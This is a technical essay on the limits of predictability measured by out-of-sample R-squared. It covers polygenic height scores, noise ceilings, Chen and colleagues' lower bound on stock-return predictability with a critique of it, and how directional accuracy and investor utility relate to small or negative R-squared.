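How well would a polygenic score from the same people predict height? Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived a formula for the correlation between predicted and true genetic values in new people:

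accuracy = √[λh²/(1 + λh²)]

Here h² is the heritability and λ is now the number of people divided by the number of independent variants, n/p. Squaring the accuracy and multiplying by h² gives the squared correlation between the score and the trait itself:

h² × nh²/(nh² + p)

With an h² of 57.6%, 5,306 people and 50,000 independent variants, a forecast could predict only about 3% of the variation, even though the same data gave a range of 46% to 69% for h². Predicting half of the 57.6% would take about 87,000 people, and predicting nine tenths of it would take about 780,000.

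The 3% is a squared correlation. R²_OOS would match it only if the score were shrunk first, because the raw slopes make the scores far too spread out. Without shrinkage, R²_OOS would be h² − p/n, or about −9. Apart from a small refinement, the earlier table for the Fragile Families Challenge is based on the same formula.

Daetwyler and colleagues checked the accuracy formula on simulated data. With a heritability of 0.5 and as many people as variants, the formula predicted an accuracy of 0.577 and the simulations gave 0.578. For continuous traits, the errors were mostly within a few percent across a wide range of settings. They call the formula an upper bound on accuracy, but it describes a method that uses all the variants. If a few variants carried most of the signal, a method that found them could do better.

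Accuracy is lower for diseases because a yes-or-no diagnosis carries less information than a measurement. For a disease that affects 10% of people, with a heritability of 0.5 for the underlying risk, accuracy is 0.38 when there are as many people as variants, compared with 0.58 for a measured trait with the same heritability. Recruiting equal numbers of patients and healthy people raises it to 0.53. *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies* found that the formula for such samples gives values that are too low, particularly when the disease is rare and the heritability is high.

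For height, samples eventually became large enough to compare the variation explained with the estimated ceiling. The first three large studies, described in *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, explained about 5% of the variation. The study that followed in 2010 explained about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. The largest study, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022), explained about 40% for people of European ancestry, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*.

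| Studies | People | Significant variants | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three large studies | over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| 2010 | over 180,000 | 180 | about 10% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | about 40% |

The early figures are well below the formula's predictions of 21% with 50,000 people and 39% with 180,000. This is mainly because those studies counted only variants that had passed a strict significance test, while the formula assumes a score built from all variants.

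According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*, the 12,111 variants account for nearly all the common-variant heritability of height in Europeans. If so, the ceiling is not far above 40%, and the Finnish estimate of 57.6% was probably too high, since even the lower end of its interval was 46%. A 2010 analysis of the same Finnish data gave even higher estimates, 62.5% or 73.8% depending on the method. Still, that analysis of about 5,000 people correctly indicated that most of the signal had yet to be found, when the known variants explained about 10% or less.

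Twin studies put the total heritability of height at about 80%. They compare identical with non-identical twins, so they also capture rare variants. The 2026 sequencing study of 672,976 people looks for part of the remaining gap among rare variants outside protein-coding genes.

### Ancestry and family

The usual objection to heritability estimates is that variants can predict a trait without causing it. If people in one region are taller because of their diet, every variant that is more common there will predict height. Janson and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring the 100 directions in which their genetic data varied most, since the first few largely reflect where people come from. This removes broad regional differences but may leave finer ones.

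A similar problem arises in families because children inherit their parents' variants and also grow up in their parents' homes. A variant that makes parents more likely to stay in education could predict their children's grades even if it had no effect on the children who inherit it. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share a home but differ in which variants they inherited.

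These objections are serious for anyone studying causes, but less so for a forecaster. A variant that is correlated with region or type of home does help to predict the outcome, so the population R-squared should include its contribution. But the population R-squared is specific to one population. If the new cases come from somewhere else, the same variant may not be correlated with either, and the forecasts may be less accurate.

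### Extrapolating a learning curve

Cross-validation on subsets of the data shows how R²_OOS rises with the size of the training sample. A researcher can estimate the population R² by extrapolating this curve to an unlimited sample. This requires an assumption about the curve's shape but no theory about the predictors, and it works with any forecasting method, including ones too complicated for the other estimates.

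If the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, two points are enough:

estimated limit = 2 × (R²_OOS at n) − (R²_OOS at n/2)

For least squares with 10 predictors and a population R-squared of 0.20, the expected R²_OOS against the training mean is −0.005 with 50 people and 0.11 with 100. Extrapolating from these two scores gives an estimated limit of 0.225, close to the population value. Real scores are noisy, however, and extrapolation magnifies the noise. If each score had an independent standard error of 0.1, the estimated limit would have a standard error of 0.22.

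Guo and Wachter simulated series of increasing length, which gives a learning curve with almost no noise because each point is a median over 1,000 histories. Extrapolating from the original length and twice that length gives a limit of 0.04%. Extrapolating from five and ten times the original length gives 0.11%, which matches the R²_OOS they obtained with the true slopes. The first estimate is too low because the forecasts use expanding windows that always start with 20 years of data, so doubling the series does not halve the average shortfall.

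Extrapolation works even less well when the signal consists of many small effects. Daetwyler's formula implies that the following two populations are nearly indistinguishable in small samples, although one is twice as predictable as the other. The scores assume optimal shrinkage.

| Cases | 1,000 predictors, R²_pop = 0.20 | 4,000 predictors, R²_pop = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
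| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| 100,000 | 0.190 | 0.364 |

With few cases, both curves are nearly straight lines, and their slope depends only on the square of R²_pop divided by p. Even a careful fit to the early part of the curve therefore cannot separate R²_pop from p.

An extrapolated curve is better at predicting how much a moderately larger sample would help than at finding the ceiling on R-squared. A 1/n curve through the first two rows of the height table levels off at 12%, but the third study reached 40%. The larger samples let researchers detect thousands of new variants and add them to the model. If a curve does flatten, it may have reached only the limit of that forecasting method, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relation.

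### Measuring the outcome twice

Repeated measurements give an upper limit on predictability, called a noise ceiling, without any forecasting model. If a neuroscientist shows a person the same picture twice and records the brain's response each time, the picture cannot explain why the two responses differ. Suppose the noise in the two recordings is independent and equally large, and the responses have a correlation of 0.4 across many pictures. Then the picture accounts for 40% of the variance in a single response, so no model that uses only the picture can have a population R-squared above 0.4.

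A low score is easier to interpret next to such a ceiling. An R²_OOS of 0.3 would be mediocre if the ceiling were 0.9 but very good if it were 0.4. The ceiling also depends on what the researcher is forecasting. With a single-measurement ceiling of r, the ceiling for an average of k measurements is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.73 for four measurements and an r of 0.4. A score for averaged responses therefore needs a ceiling for averaged responses.

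The ceiling applies only to predictors that stay the same between the two measurements. A model that used a record of how tired the person was each time could exceed it, because tiredness might explain some of what looked like noise. If a questionnaire produces the same error for the same person both times, however, the error counts as signal, and the ceiling is too high for predicting the person's true state. The noise in brain scans also tends to be correlated over time, and Janson and colleagues note that this makes the explainable share especially hard to estimate.

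A noise ceiling does not guarantee that the available predictors can come close to it. People's height barely changes between two measurements a day apart, so its ceiling is close to 1, but this does not show how much of the variation in height DNA can predict. Many outcomes also cannot be repeated. Researchers can ask a teenager about school grades twice to learn how reliable the answers are, but they cannot rerun the teenager's life from age nine or the stock market's history since 1926.

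## Can a failed forecast show that more is predictable?

Researchers usually discard a model that forecasts worse than predicting the average would. Chen and colleagues argue for first working out how badly the model would have done if there had been nothing to predict. If it did better than that, it must have picked up some signal, and the difference gives a lower limit on the population R-squared. Using this method, they conclude that at least 19% of the variation in monthly American stock returns is predictable, although the best forecast they could produce had an R²_OOS of 2%.

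### How badly should a useless model do?

The method works for any forecast that is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, provided the weights depend only on the predictors. The past average qualifies, with a weight of 1/n on every outcome, and so do least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Each training outcome is signal plus noise, so the forecast has two parts as well:

forecast = (weighted sum of the signals) + (weighted sum of the noise)

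If the noise terms are independent and all have variance σ_e², the second part has variance Lσ_e², where L is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the cases in the evaluation sample. Chen and colleagues call L the limits-to-learning gap. For the average of n past observations, L is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so the variance is σ_e²/n, the usual error variance of a sample mean.

The first part can also differ from the true signal, for example because a penalty has shrunk the coefficients. This adds another squared error, which is hard to estimate but cannot be negative. The cross products average out in large samples, so

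MSE ≥ σ_e² + Lσ_e² = (1 + L)σ_e²

Dividing by the outcome's variance turns the left side into 1 − R²_OOS, and σ_e² into 1 − R²_pop. (The benchmark is a forecast of zero for an outcome with a mean of zero, so it has no estimation error of its own.) Rearranging gives

R²_pop ≥ (R²_OOS + L)/(1 + L)

In the earlier example, with ten training cases and a signal that is either up or down, the expected R²_OOS was zero. Each forecast was the average of five outcomes, so L = 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2 and the bound is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. The bound equals the population R-squared because the group averages are right on average and the first part of the forecast contains no error.

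For least squares with normally distributed predictors and no intercept, L is about p/(n − p − 1). With 100 training cases and 33 predictors, L is about 33/66 = 0.5. If the predictors were useless, the model's MSE would be 1.5 times the noise variance and its expected R²_OOS would be −0.50, so the bound would be (−0.50 + 0.50)/1.5 = 0. If the model instead scores −0.30, its forecasts are still much worse than the benchmark, but the bound is (−0.30 + 0.50)/1.5, or about 13%.

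For least squares, this is just the earlier formula for the expected R²_OOS, solved for R²_pop, and adjusted R-squared estimates the same quantity from the training sample alone. Tipton makes a similar correction for leave-one-out cross-validation. Chen and colleagues' version is more useful when a model has more coefficients than cases, because L is still defined for a ridge regression but adjusted R-squared is not.

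L does not depend on the outcomes. In a discussion of Chen and colleagues at a Singapore conference in May 2026, the economist Svetlana Bryzgalova imagined using the same predictors for three targets: market returns, the same returns in shuffled order, and random numbers. L is the same for all three. The model should score about −L on the shuffled returns and the random numbers, and somewhat better on the actual returns if they are predictable.

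### A model built to overfit

When L is small, the bound is almost the same as R²_OOS itself. In Bryzgalova's example, a regression on the dividend-price ratio with 720 months of data, L is about 0.003. Chen and colleagues deliberately overfit a model to get a larger L.

They start from a standard set of monthly financial series, including the market return, and draw 20,000 random weighted sums of them. They pass each sum through one of two functions, tanh or ReLU. Tanh flattens at large values, which limits the influence of extreme months, while ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ridge regression then predicts the outcome from the resulting "random features". With 684 training months, there are about 29 features per month.

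The ridge penalty is weak. A stronger one would lower L but increase the error in the signal part of the forecast, which the bound does not include. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the model forecasts better, but the correction becomes negligible. The weakly penalised model is therefore useful only for measuring predictability, not for forecasting.

The bound is an estimate, so Chen and colleagues subtract 1.65 standard errors from it to get a value that should lie below R²_pop in 95% of samples. Their formula assumes that the noise is symmetric and has tails like those of a normal distribution. They note in their May 2026 slides that the formula can be adapted to other tails.

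This margin has to be large. If nothing is predictable, the variance of the bound is at least

[4L/m + 2L²/m + 2L²/r] / (1 + L)²

where r is the smallest of n, m and p. (Chen and colleagues do not print this expression, but it follows from their variance formulas.) In the example with 33 predictors and an L of 0.5, an evaluation sample of 100 cases gives a standard error of at least 13 percentage points, as large as the 13% bound itself. With 420 evaluation months and thousands of features, the standard error is at least 7 points when L is 1 and 8 points when L is 2. A 95% bound of 19% would thus need an uncorrected bound of about 30%.

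The paper contains two slips that matter to anyone using the method. The standard error depends on the unknown noise variance, so Chen and colleagues try a range of possible values to find an upper limit. But the formula printed in the appendix takes the minimum over that range, which is zero because the range includes a noise variance of zero. They presumably mean the maximum. The second slip is in the main text, which divides by the square root of the number of training months instead of the number of evaluation months, which the appendix uses. If the code also uses training months, the margins are about a fifth too small. Readers can check this because the code is public.

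### Neural networks and other methods

Training changes the features a neural network computes, so the network's forecast is not normally a weighted sum of outcomes with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues rely on a 2021 theorem by Yang and Littwin, which implies that the forecast becomes approximately linear in the outcomes as the network's layers become very wide. This lets them calculate L for the network as well.

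Bryzgalova objects that the networks used in practice are interesting because they learn features. The method also excludes random forests, boosted trees (which fit each tree to the errors of the previous ones) and even ridge regression if cross-validation chooses the penalty, since the weights then depend on the outcomes. In 10 of the 13 well-known finance papers she lists, the bound doesn't cover the best method.

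This objection affects how researchers can calculate the bound more than what the bound implies. R²_pop depends on the outcome and the predictors, so a valid lower bound from a ridge regression holds whatever model someone uses later. A researcher whose random forest failed has to fit a separate ridge regression to the same data to get the bound. Even then, a better model may not be able to reach the bound with the data available.

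### Simulations with a known answer

Chen and colleagues tested the bound using artificial outcomes. They kept the real predictors, generated a signal from them, and added independent normal noise so that R²_pop was 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. They trained the model with between 100 and 20,000 random features on data from 1933 to 1989 and scored it on data from 1990 to 2024.

As the number of features grew, R²_OOS fell quickly, but the bound usually rose toward the true value or stayed level. The uncorrected bound was sometimes too high, for example when nothing was predictable, but the 95% bound stayed below the true value throughout.

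The test is somewhat favourable because the artificial signal used the same function as the features, either tanh or ReLU, so the model had the right form. This should make the bound tighter than it would be for an unknown relation. The figures also appear to show one simulated history for each setting, but checking whether a 95% bound fails no more than 5% of the time would require hundreds of histories.

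### Results for American financial series

The real data come from Goyal and Welch's collection, with the same training and evaluation periods. For each series, Chen and colleagues subtract the average over the previous 36 months and divide by the standard deviation over those months, then cut off values beyond ±3, and then remove the part that the series' own previous value predicts. The table gives the 95% bounds from the December 2025 paper and from the revised results in Chen and colleagues' May slides. The last column is the highest R²_OOS from any ridge model in the December paper, including one that first selects and combines predictors.

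| Series | tanh, December | tanh, May | ReLU, December | ReLU, May | Best R²_OOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 6% | 19% | 20% | 2% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 24% | 24% | 33% | 35% | 2% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 26% | 24% | 38% | 38% | 15% |
| Dividend payout ratio | 67% | 69% | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 23% | 16% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Variance of stock returns | 17% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
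| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 13% | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Long-term yield | 27% | 24% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Term spread | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Default yield spread | 27% | 30% | 4% | 15% | 14% |

The other four series have bounds of at most 9%. The model used to calculate the bounds had a negative R²_OOS for every series except the payout ratio.

The two kinds of feature often give different bounds, as they do for the variance of stock returns, and Bryzgalova asks which bound a reader should believe. In principle both can be right, because a lower bound of 0% does not contradict one of 17%. Models also predict 8% of the term spread, where both bounds are zero, and this is consistent for the same reason. The changes between December and May are harder to dismiss. For the default yield spread, the ReLU bound rose from 4% to 15% even though the training and evaluation periods did not change.

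Bryzgalova also points out that the bounds apply to the processed series. The dividend-price ratio is so persistent that monthly surprises make up only about 3.5% of its variance. Predicting 33% of the variance of those surprises would therefore explain just 1.2% of the variance of the ratio itself, which she considers marginal.

That seems too harsh for this series. The surprises are the right target because the last value already predicts most of the level. Dividends change slowly, so nearly all of the monthly surprise in the dividend-price ratio comes from the stock price. Predicting a third of that surprise would mean predicting close to a third of the variation in market returns, which is an even stronger claim than the 19%.

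The processing matters more for market returns. By Bryzgalova's count, cutting off values beyond ±3 affects 25 months between 1926 and 2024, including October 1987 and four months in 2008. She cites research finding that returns are much more predictable in recessions, so this step may remove some of the signal. Subtracting the 36-month average adds predictability. Even if raw returns are pure chance, anyone who knows the last 36 of them can predict 1/37, or 2.7%, of the variation in the processed series, because they already know the average that will be subtracted from next month's return. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this effect, which is small next to 19% but larger than the 2% that their best model achieved.

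### Is 19% a month believable?

An R-squared of 19% would be extremely high for monthly stock returns. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* reports an average of 4.1% against the historical mean for 17 industry portfolios, using a method that adapts the length of its training window, and even that is high. If 14 uncorrelated predictors each had an R-squared of 0.14%, which Guo and Wachter estimate for the average predictor, their combined R-squared would be about 2%. The remaining 17 or so percentage points would have to come from nonlinear effects and from interactions between predictors.

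One way to judge the size of the claim is to convert it into a Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Chen and colleagues show that for an investor who knows the true relation, the average squared Sharpe ratio is R²_pop/(1 − R²_pop). They do not apply this to their 19%, but the arithmetic is short:

monthly Sharpe ratio = √(0.19/0.81) = 0.48

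annual Sharpe ratio = 0.48 × √12 = 1.7

A strategy that invests more when the expected return is higher would have a somewhat lower ratio over the whole period, about 1.4 if expected returns were normally distributed, because the size of the investment also varies. Holding stocks gives a ratio of about 0.4 a year with the average return and standard deviation in Kolev and Karapandza's data. An R-squared of 2% corresponds to a ratio of 0.5.

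The high Sharpe ratio does not refute the claim, since it belongs to an investor who knows the true relation, and no such investor need exist. The 19% is even compatible with the 2%. Suppose the signal consists of about 1,100 uncorrelated effects of similar size. By the large-sample ridge formula used earlier for the Fragile Families Challenge, the best ridge forecasts from 684 months would then have an R²_OOS of 2%. To reach half of the 19%, a forecaster would need about 5,400 months of data, or nearly 450 years. (These figures are not in the paper either.)

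So Chen and colleagues could be right that returns are highly predictable in principle, even if investors cannot profit from it. This weakens the practical advice in Chen and colleagues' slides to look for a better model when the bound is high. Better knowledge of the relation might close the gap, but the gap might remain until there are centuries of new data. Tipton draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar algebra and advises researchers to attempt prediction where they already know that the predictors explain a lot.

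The slides also propose a test of whether a researcher already has the final model. It rejects this if

L(1 − R²_OOS)/(1 + L)

is significantly above zero. The expression estimates the smallest possible gap between R²_pop and R²_OOS. In one of their examples, an L of 0.25 and an R²_OOS of −5% give a bound of 16%, so the gap is 21 points. But the gap is just as real when there is nothing to predict. A model fitted to pure noise scores −L, which makes the expression equal to L, and with enough data the test rejects. The better model in that case is a forecast of zero. Only the bound on R²_pop can indicate whether there is any signal left to look for.

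### What it would mean for theories of prices

Chen and colleagues also use the bound to test economic theories. In standard models, investors value an extra dollar more in bad times than in good ones, and a high Sharpe ratio implies that this valuation varies a great deal. It is already hard to get enough variation from these models to explain ordinary stock returns. If investors knew the relation behind the 19%, the models would need much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors do not know it, because they face the same shortage of data as economists.

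They add that learning from many predictors could explain why stock prices vary more than dividends seem to justify. In their model, investors estimate the predictors' effects from past data, and noise in these estimates adds at least Lσ_e² to the variance of prices. This is true, but a large L requires a weak penalty, and investors who expected weak signals would use a strong one. If investors are right on average about how strong the signals are, prices cannot vary more, on average, than the predictable part of dividends, because a well-calibrated forecast never varies more than what it forecasts. Prices would show excess volatility only if investors expected more predictability than there is.

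### Do high bounds go with good forecasts?

If the bounds measure something real, series with higher bounds should be easier to predict. In the December paper, the tanh bounds have a correlation of 0.80 with the best R²_OOS from the models that select predictors, and with the May results the correlation is 0.85. Chen and colleagues find this noteworthy because the model behind the bounds itself forecasts poorly.

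However, the correlation depends heavily on the payout ratio, which has by far the highest bound and the highest score. Without that series, the correlation recalculated from the published tables is 0.30 for December and 0.48 for May. With 13 series left, neither is significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

The payout ratio is also unusual because it compares dividends with earnings and so involves no market prices. Companies typically report earnings every quarter, so monthly figures have to fill in the months between reports, which by itself can make the changes easier to predict. A high score for such a series is believable but is little help in judging whether stock returns have a hidden signal. The earnings-price ratio and the default yield spread provide better evidence, since models predicted about 15% of the variation in each and both had bounds of at least 24% with tanh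 features. But the long-term yield had a best score of only 1%, despite a bound of 27%.

### How a positive bound can arise without a signal

For the bound to hold, the noise must have the same variance in the training and evaluation periods. The forecasts inherit their noise from the training period, while the outcomes that set the scale of R²_OOS come from the evaluation period. Suppose there is no signal, L is 1, and the noise variance is 0.8 in training and 1 in evaluation. The MSE is then 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and R²_OOS is −0.8, so the formula gives

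(−0.8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 10%

although nothing is predictable. This example is not from the paper. In general, if the training variance is a fraction q of the evaluation variance, the false bound is L(1 − q)/(1 + L). A quieter evaluation period has the opposite effect and makes the bound too low.

Chen and colleagues divide each series by its recent standard deviation to address the problem of changing volatility. They also simulated unpredictable outcomes whose volatility rises and falls, and the 95% bound held with and without this standardisation. But the simulated volatility has the same long-run average in both periods, and a shock to the variance fades by half in about 14 months, so average volatility over the 57 and 35 years will be nearly equal. The simulation therefore does not cover a lasting difference in volatility between the periods, even though Chen and colleagues split the data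 in 1990 because they regard the spread of electronic trading as a structural break.

A moderate difference in variance would not explain the 19% by itself. With an L of 2 and no signal, the training variance would have to be 28% lower to give an uncorrected bound of 19%, and nearly half as large to give a 95% bound of 19%. A gap that wide seems unlikely for standardised market returns. A smaller gap combined with some luck seems more plausible.

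The second assumption requires the noise to be independent of the predictors at all dates, including later ones. The predictors can still trend, and even the true relation can change, which would only make the bound more conservative. But this month's surprise must not affect next month's predictors, and a surprise in stock prices does, because it changes the dividend-price ratio. The predictors also include the previous value of the target, so the assumption fails for every series in the table.

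If the noise is not independent of the predictors, the weights in the forecast depend partly on the noise they multiply, and the variance of the noise part may not be Lσ_e². Chen and colleagues do not work out the size or direction of this error. Their simulations cannot reveal it because they draw the noise independently of the real predictors. Returns feed back into valuation ratios, and this feedback made high test statistics more common by chance in Kolev and Karapandza's simulations, so there is reason to worry. A better test would simulate unpredictable returns, build prices and valuation ratios from them, and check whether the 95% bound stays at or below zero.

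A third problem is selection, because each figure in the December paper is the highest 95% bound over all the model sizes tried, from 100 to 20,000 features. A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error for one size chosen in advance. If five sizes had independent errors, the chance that at least one bound was too high would be 23%. The true chance is probably lower because the larger models include the smaller ones' features, but readers also see two sets of bounds for each series and naturally remember the higher one.

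Small changes in method can also change the bound substantially. Bryzgalova puts L at roughly 1 to 3 for these models and R²_OOS at −0.8 to −2.5, so the numerator is a small difference between two large numbers. With an L of 2, the bound is 10% if R²_OOS is −1.70 and 6.7% if it is −1.80. The random draw of the features, the penalty, the 36-month window and the cut-off at ±3 could each cause a change of that size. A table of the market-return bound for, say, 100 random draws would be easy to produce and would show how much the draw matters.

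Shuffling the returns separately within the training and evaluation periods would help to separate a real signal from a difference in noise variance, because it removes the signal but keeps the difference. Shuffling across the whole sample, as in Bryzgalova's thought experiment, would hide that difference by mixing quiet and turbulent periods. If the average bound over many within-period shuffles is clearly above zero, part of the original bound comes from unequal variance. Researchers could also swap the two periods. In the example with an L of 1, training on the noisier period and testing on the quieter one would change the false bound from 10% to −12.5%. A stable signal should give a positive bound in both directions if L is large and the sample is long enough.

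## Can a forecast be useful when its out-of-sample R-squared is near zero or negative?

Squared error penalises a forecast for being the wrong size, even if it leads to the right decision. Suppose an investor buys stocks because she expects them to beat safe assets by 3% next month, and they do so by only 1%. She has still made money, but her squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a benchmark forecast of zero, so R²_OOS for that month is −3.

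Sometimes forecasts only need to rank stocks correctly. Suppose the forecasts for two stocks are 3% and 1%, and the stocks then lose 4% and 6%. Both forecasts are seven points too high, but buying the first stock and betting against the second earns 2%.

A model's gain over the benchmark is 2g(y − b) − g². If an investor's position is proportional to g, the first term is proportional to the profit beyond what the average return would give. The second term penalizes the size of the forecast and affects squared error but not profit. Forecasts with a calibration slope between 0 and 0.5 therefore make money on average and still have a negative R²_OOS.

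### How often is the direction right?

*A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) derives the highest R²_OOS, against a benchmark of zero, that a forecaster can expect if they get the sign of the return right in a fraction *a* of cases. The key assumption is that the forecaster is no more likely to be right about large moves than about small ones.

If the forecast's sign is D (+1 or −1), the return has the same sign with probability a and the opposite sign with probability 1 − a. The expected return is therefore

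D × (2a − 1) × (expected size of the move)

This is also the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. Its errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so R²_OOS is the average squared forecast divided by the average squared return:

R²_OOS = κ(2a − 1)²

Here κ is the average of the squared expected size of the move, divided by the average squared return. It would be 0.64 if returns were normally distributed around zero. Extreme returns lower it, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

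The table uses 0.55. The last column is for a forecaster who predicts a move of typical size every day, as if sure of the direction. The same algebra gives an R²_OOS of κ(4a − 3).

| Correct signs | R²_OOS, best-sized forecasts | R²_OOS, forecasts as large as a typical move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −55% |
| 52% | 0.09% | −51% |
| 55% | 0.55% | −44% |
| 60% | 2.2% | −33% |
| 75% | 14% | 0% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% |

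Zhang puts the usual directional accuracy of financial forecasts at 55% to 60%, so even forecasts of the best size should have an R²_OOS of only about 0.5% to 2%. At 55% accuracy, the best size is only a tenth of a typical move. In Zhang's simulations, larger forecasts often had a negative R²_OOS when accuracy was modest. Some forecasts of the best size did too, when the correct signs happened to fall on days with small moves.

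If the assumption holds, counting correct signs is also a more sensitive test than R²_OOS. With 420 forecasts and 55% accuracy, the expected test statistic is 2.05 for the share of correct signs, 1.5 for the Clark–West test, and under 0.8 for R²_OOS divided by its standard error. Counting signs does better because a few extreme returns cannot dominate the result.

But a forecast's profit may depend mostly on those extreme returns. Suppose the market moves by 0.5% on 90 days and by 3% on ten, and two forecasters bet the same amount on its direction every day. The first is right on 55 of the quiet days and three of the others, or 58% overall, but loses 2% in total. The second is right on only 43 of the quiet days but eight of the others, or 51% overall, and earns 16%.

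The second forecaster could reach an R²_OOS of 2.3% by forecasting moves of 0.16%, whereas Zhang's formula gives 0.02%. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* drops the independence assumption by making the probability of a rise depend on the size of the move. Its model and an older one that links sign and size differently gave the most consistent forecasts in the paper's comparison. That doesn't show how much the link contributed, since the rival methods also differed in other ways.

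In April 2026 Zhang revised the paper and retitled it *A Nontrivial Upper Bound on the Out-of-Sample R2 in Return Forecasting*. It now compares practical models with a "coin-flip oracle" of the same directional accuracy, and presents the oracle's R²_OOS as an upper limit. Common forecasting models stayed below the limit in Zhang's tests. But no limit that depends only on the share of correct signs can hold in every case, as the 51% forecaster shows. A score above the limit could mean the forecaster predicts large moves well.

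Directional accuracy also needs a benchmark, because stocks rise more often than they fall. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, fine-tuned TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, on American stocks. An early version seemed to get the direction right about 80% of the time. When Cheung recreated the conditions of that test, always predicting a rise was right about 70% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did worse than this baseline. The model showed no skill beyond the baseline at any horizon for either the NASDAQ-100 or the S&P 500.

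### What is a small R-squared worth to an investor?

Campbell and Thompson compare R-squared with the squared Sharpe ratio of stocks. They consider an investor who wants a high expected return but subtracts γ/2 times the variance, where γ measures dislike of risk. Without a predictor, the investor holds a constant share of stocks and earns an average return above the safe rate of

S²/γ

where S is the Sharpe ratio. With a predictor, the investor holds more stocks when the expected return is higher and earns

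(S² + R²)/(γ(1 − R²))

When both S² and R² are small, the proportional increase is close to R²/S². An R-squared that is tiny compared with 100% can therefore still be large compared with S². Campbell and Thompson apply this to forecasts based on the smoothed earnings-price ratio, with their sign restrictions imposed.

| | Monthly data | Annual data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Sharpe ratio of stocks | 1.2% | 11.8% |
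| R²_OOS | 0.43% | 7.9% |
| Proportional increase in return | 36% | 67% |
| Extra return a year, γ = 1 | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Extra return a year, γ = 3 | 1.7% | 3.2% |

They add that a very high R-squared should arouse suspicion, because it would imply profits too large to believe.

In this model, half of the extra return only compensates the investor for taking more risk, so the 1.7% is worth about 0.86% a year. Campbell and Thompson also calculated the gains for an investor with γ = 3 who could hold between 0% and 150% in stocks. These often reached half a percentage point a year, before trading costs.

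The formula assumes that the investor knows the true relation. Suppose instead that the investor takes a fitted model's forecasts at face value and sets each position to the forecast divided by γσ², where σ² is the variance of returns. The benefit compared with using the benchmark forecast, after subtracting the penalty for risk, is

(benchmark MSE − model MSE)/(2γσ²) ≈ R²_OOS/(2γ)

In Campbell and Thompson's setup, if volatility is constant and positions have no limits, R²_OOS is exactly the right measure for the investor, and following forecasts with a negative score makes the investor worse off. Campbell and Thompson do not give this result, but it follows from their setup under those two conditions. Forecasts with a negative score can help only someone who bets less than they imply or uses only their direction.

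This problem doesn't show up in the Sharpe ratio, because multiplying every position by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. For positions proportional to weak forecasts, the monthly Sharpe ratio is about C√v, where C is the calibration slope and v is the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcome. With C = 0.3 and v = 1%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.03 a month, or 0.10 a year, while R²_OOS is −0.4%. Cutting every forecast to 30% of its size would raise R²_OOS to +0.09% without changing the Sharpe ratio. But the investor has to know roughly how much to cut, and may not be able to estimate that from past data.

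### Portfolios that need only the sign

Guo and Wachter avoid the question of size with what they call forecast-agnostic portfolios. They build one for each of their 46 stock market predictors, in three steps:

1. Subtract the predictor's past average from its current value, and use the result as the portfolio's weight in stocks. The portfolio then buys stocks when the predictor is above its average and bets against them when it is below.
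2. Reverse the position if this rule has lost money so far.
3. Scale the position, using the rule's past volatility, to aim for a volatility of 5% a month. Cap it at three times the investor's capital in either direction.

The portfolios use only past data, but they largely avoid the 1/t penalty on R²_OOS. Guo and Wachter explain this by noting that a regression slope is the average past return on a portfolio much like these. A forecast based on the slope therefore assumes that the portfolio will keep earning what it has earned so far. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average in the profit, which is proportional to the estimated slope, but not in the squared error, which includes the square of each mistake.

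They prove this for portfolios that size their positions with the estimated slope. If ρ is the correlation between one month's predictor value and the next, then

expected alpha ≈ (alpha if the true relation were known) × [1 − (1/t) × ρ/(1 − ρ)]

With a ρ of 0.98 and 240 months of data, the portfolio keeps about 80% of the alpha. The rest is lost to error in estimating the predictor's mean. That loss shrinks as the signal weakens, but the 1/t penalty does not depend on the signal's strength.

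The forecast-agnostic portfolios also lose money whenever they get the sign wrong. A predictor with a population R-squared of 0.14% could earn 0.19% a month at the target volatility if its sign were known. After 500 months, the estimated sign is right about 80% of the time, so estimation error reduces the expected profit by about 40%, to 0.11% a month, but does not make it negative.

Across all the predictors and months since 1926, the average alpha was 16.1 basis points (0.161%) a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57. Since 1946, it was 11.2 basis points, with a t-statistic of 4.40. The evidence comes mostly from the average, since only six of the 46 individual alphas had a t-statistic above 2, and 14 were negative. The variance risk premium had an R²_OOS of −19.51% but an alpha of only −0.11% a month.

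The alphas and R²_OOS values have a correlation of 0.18 across the predictors. The dividend payout ratio had an R²_OOS of −0.52% but one of the highest alphas, 0.59% a month. Much of that alpha came from the turbulent years before 1946.

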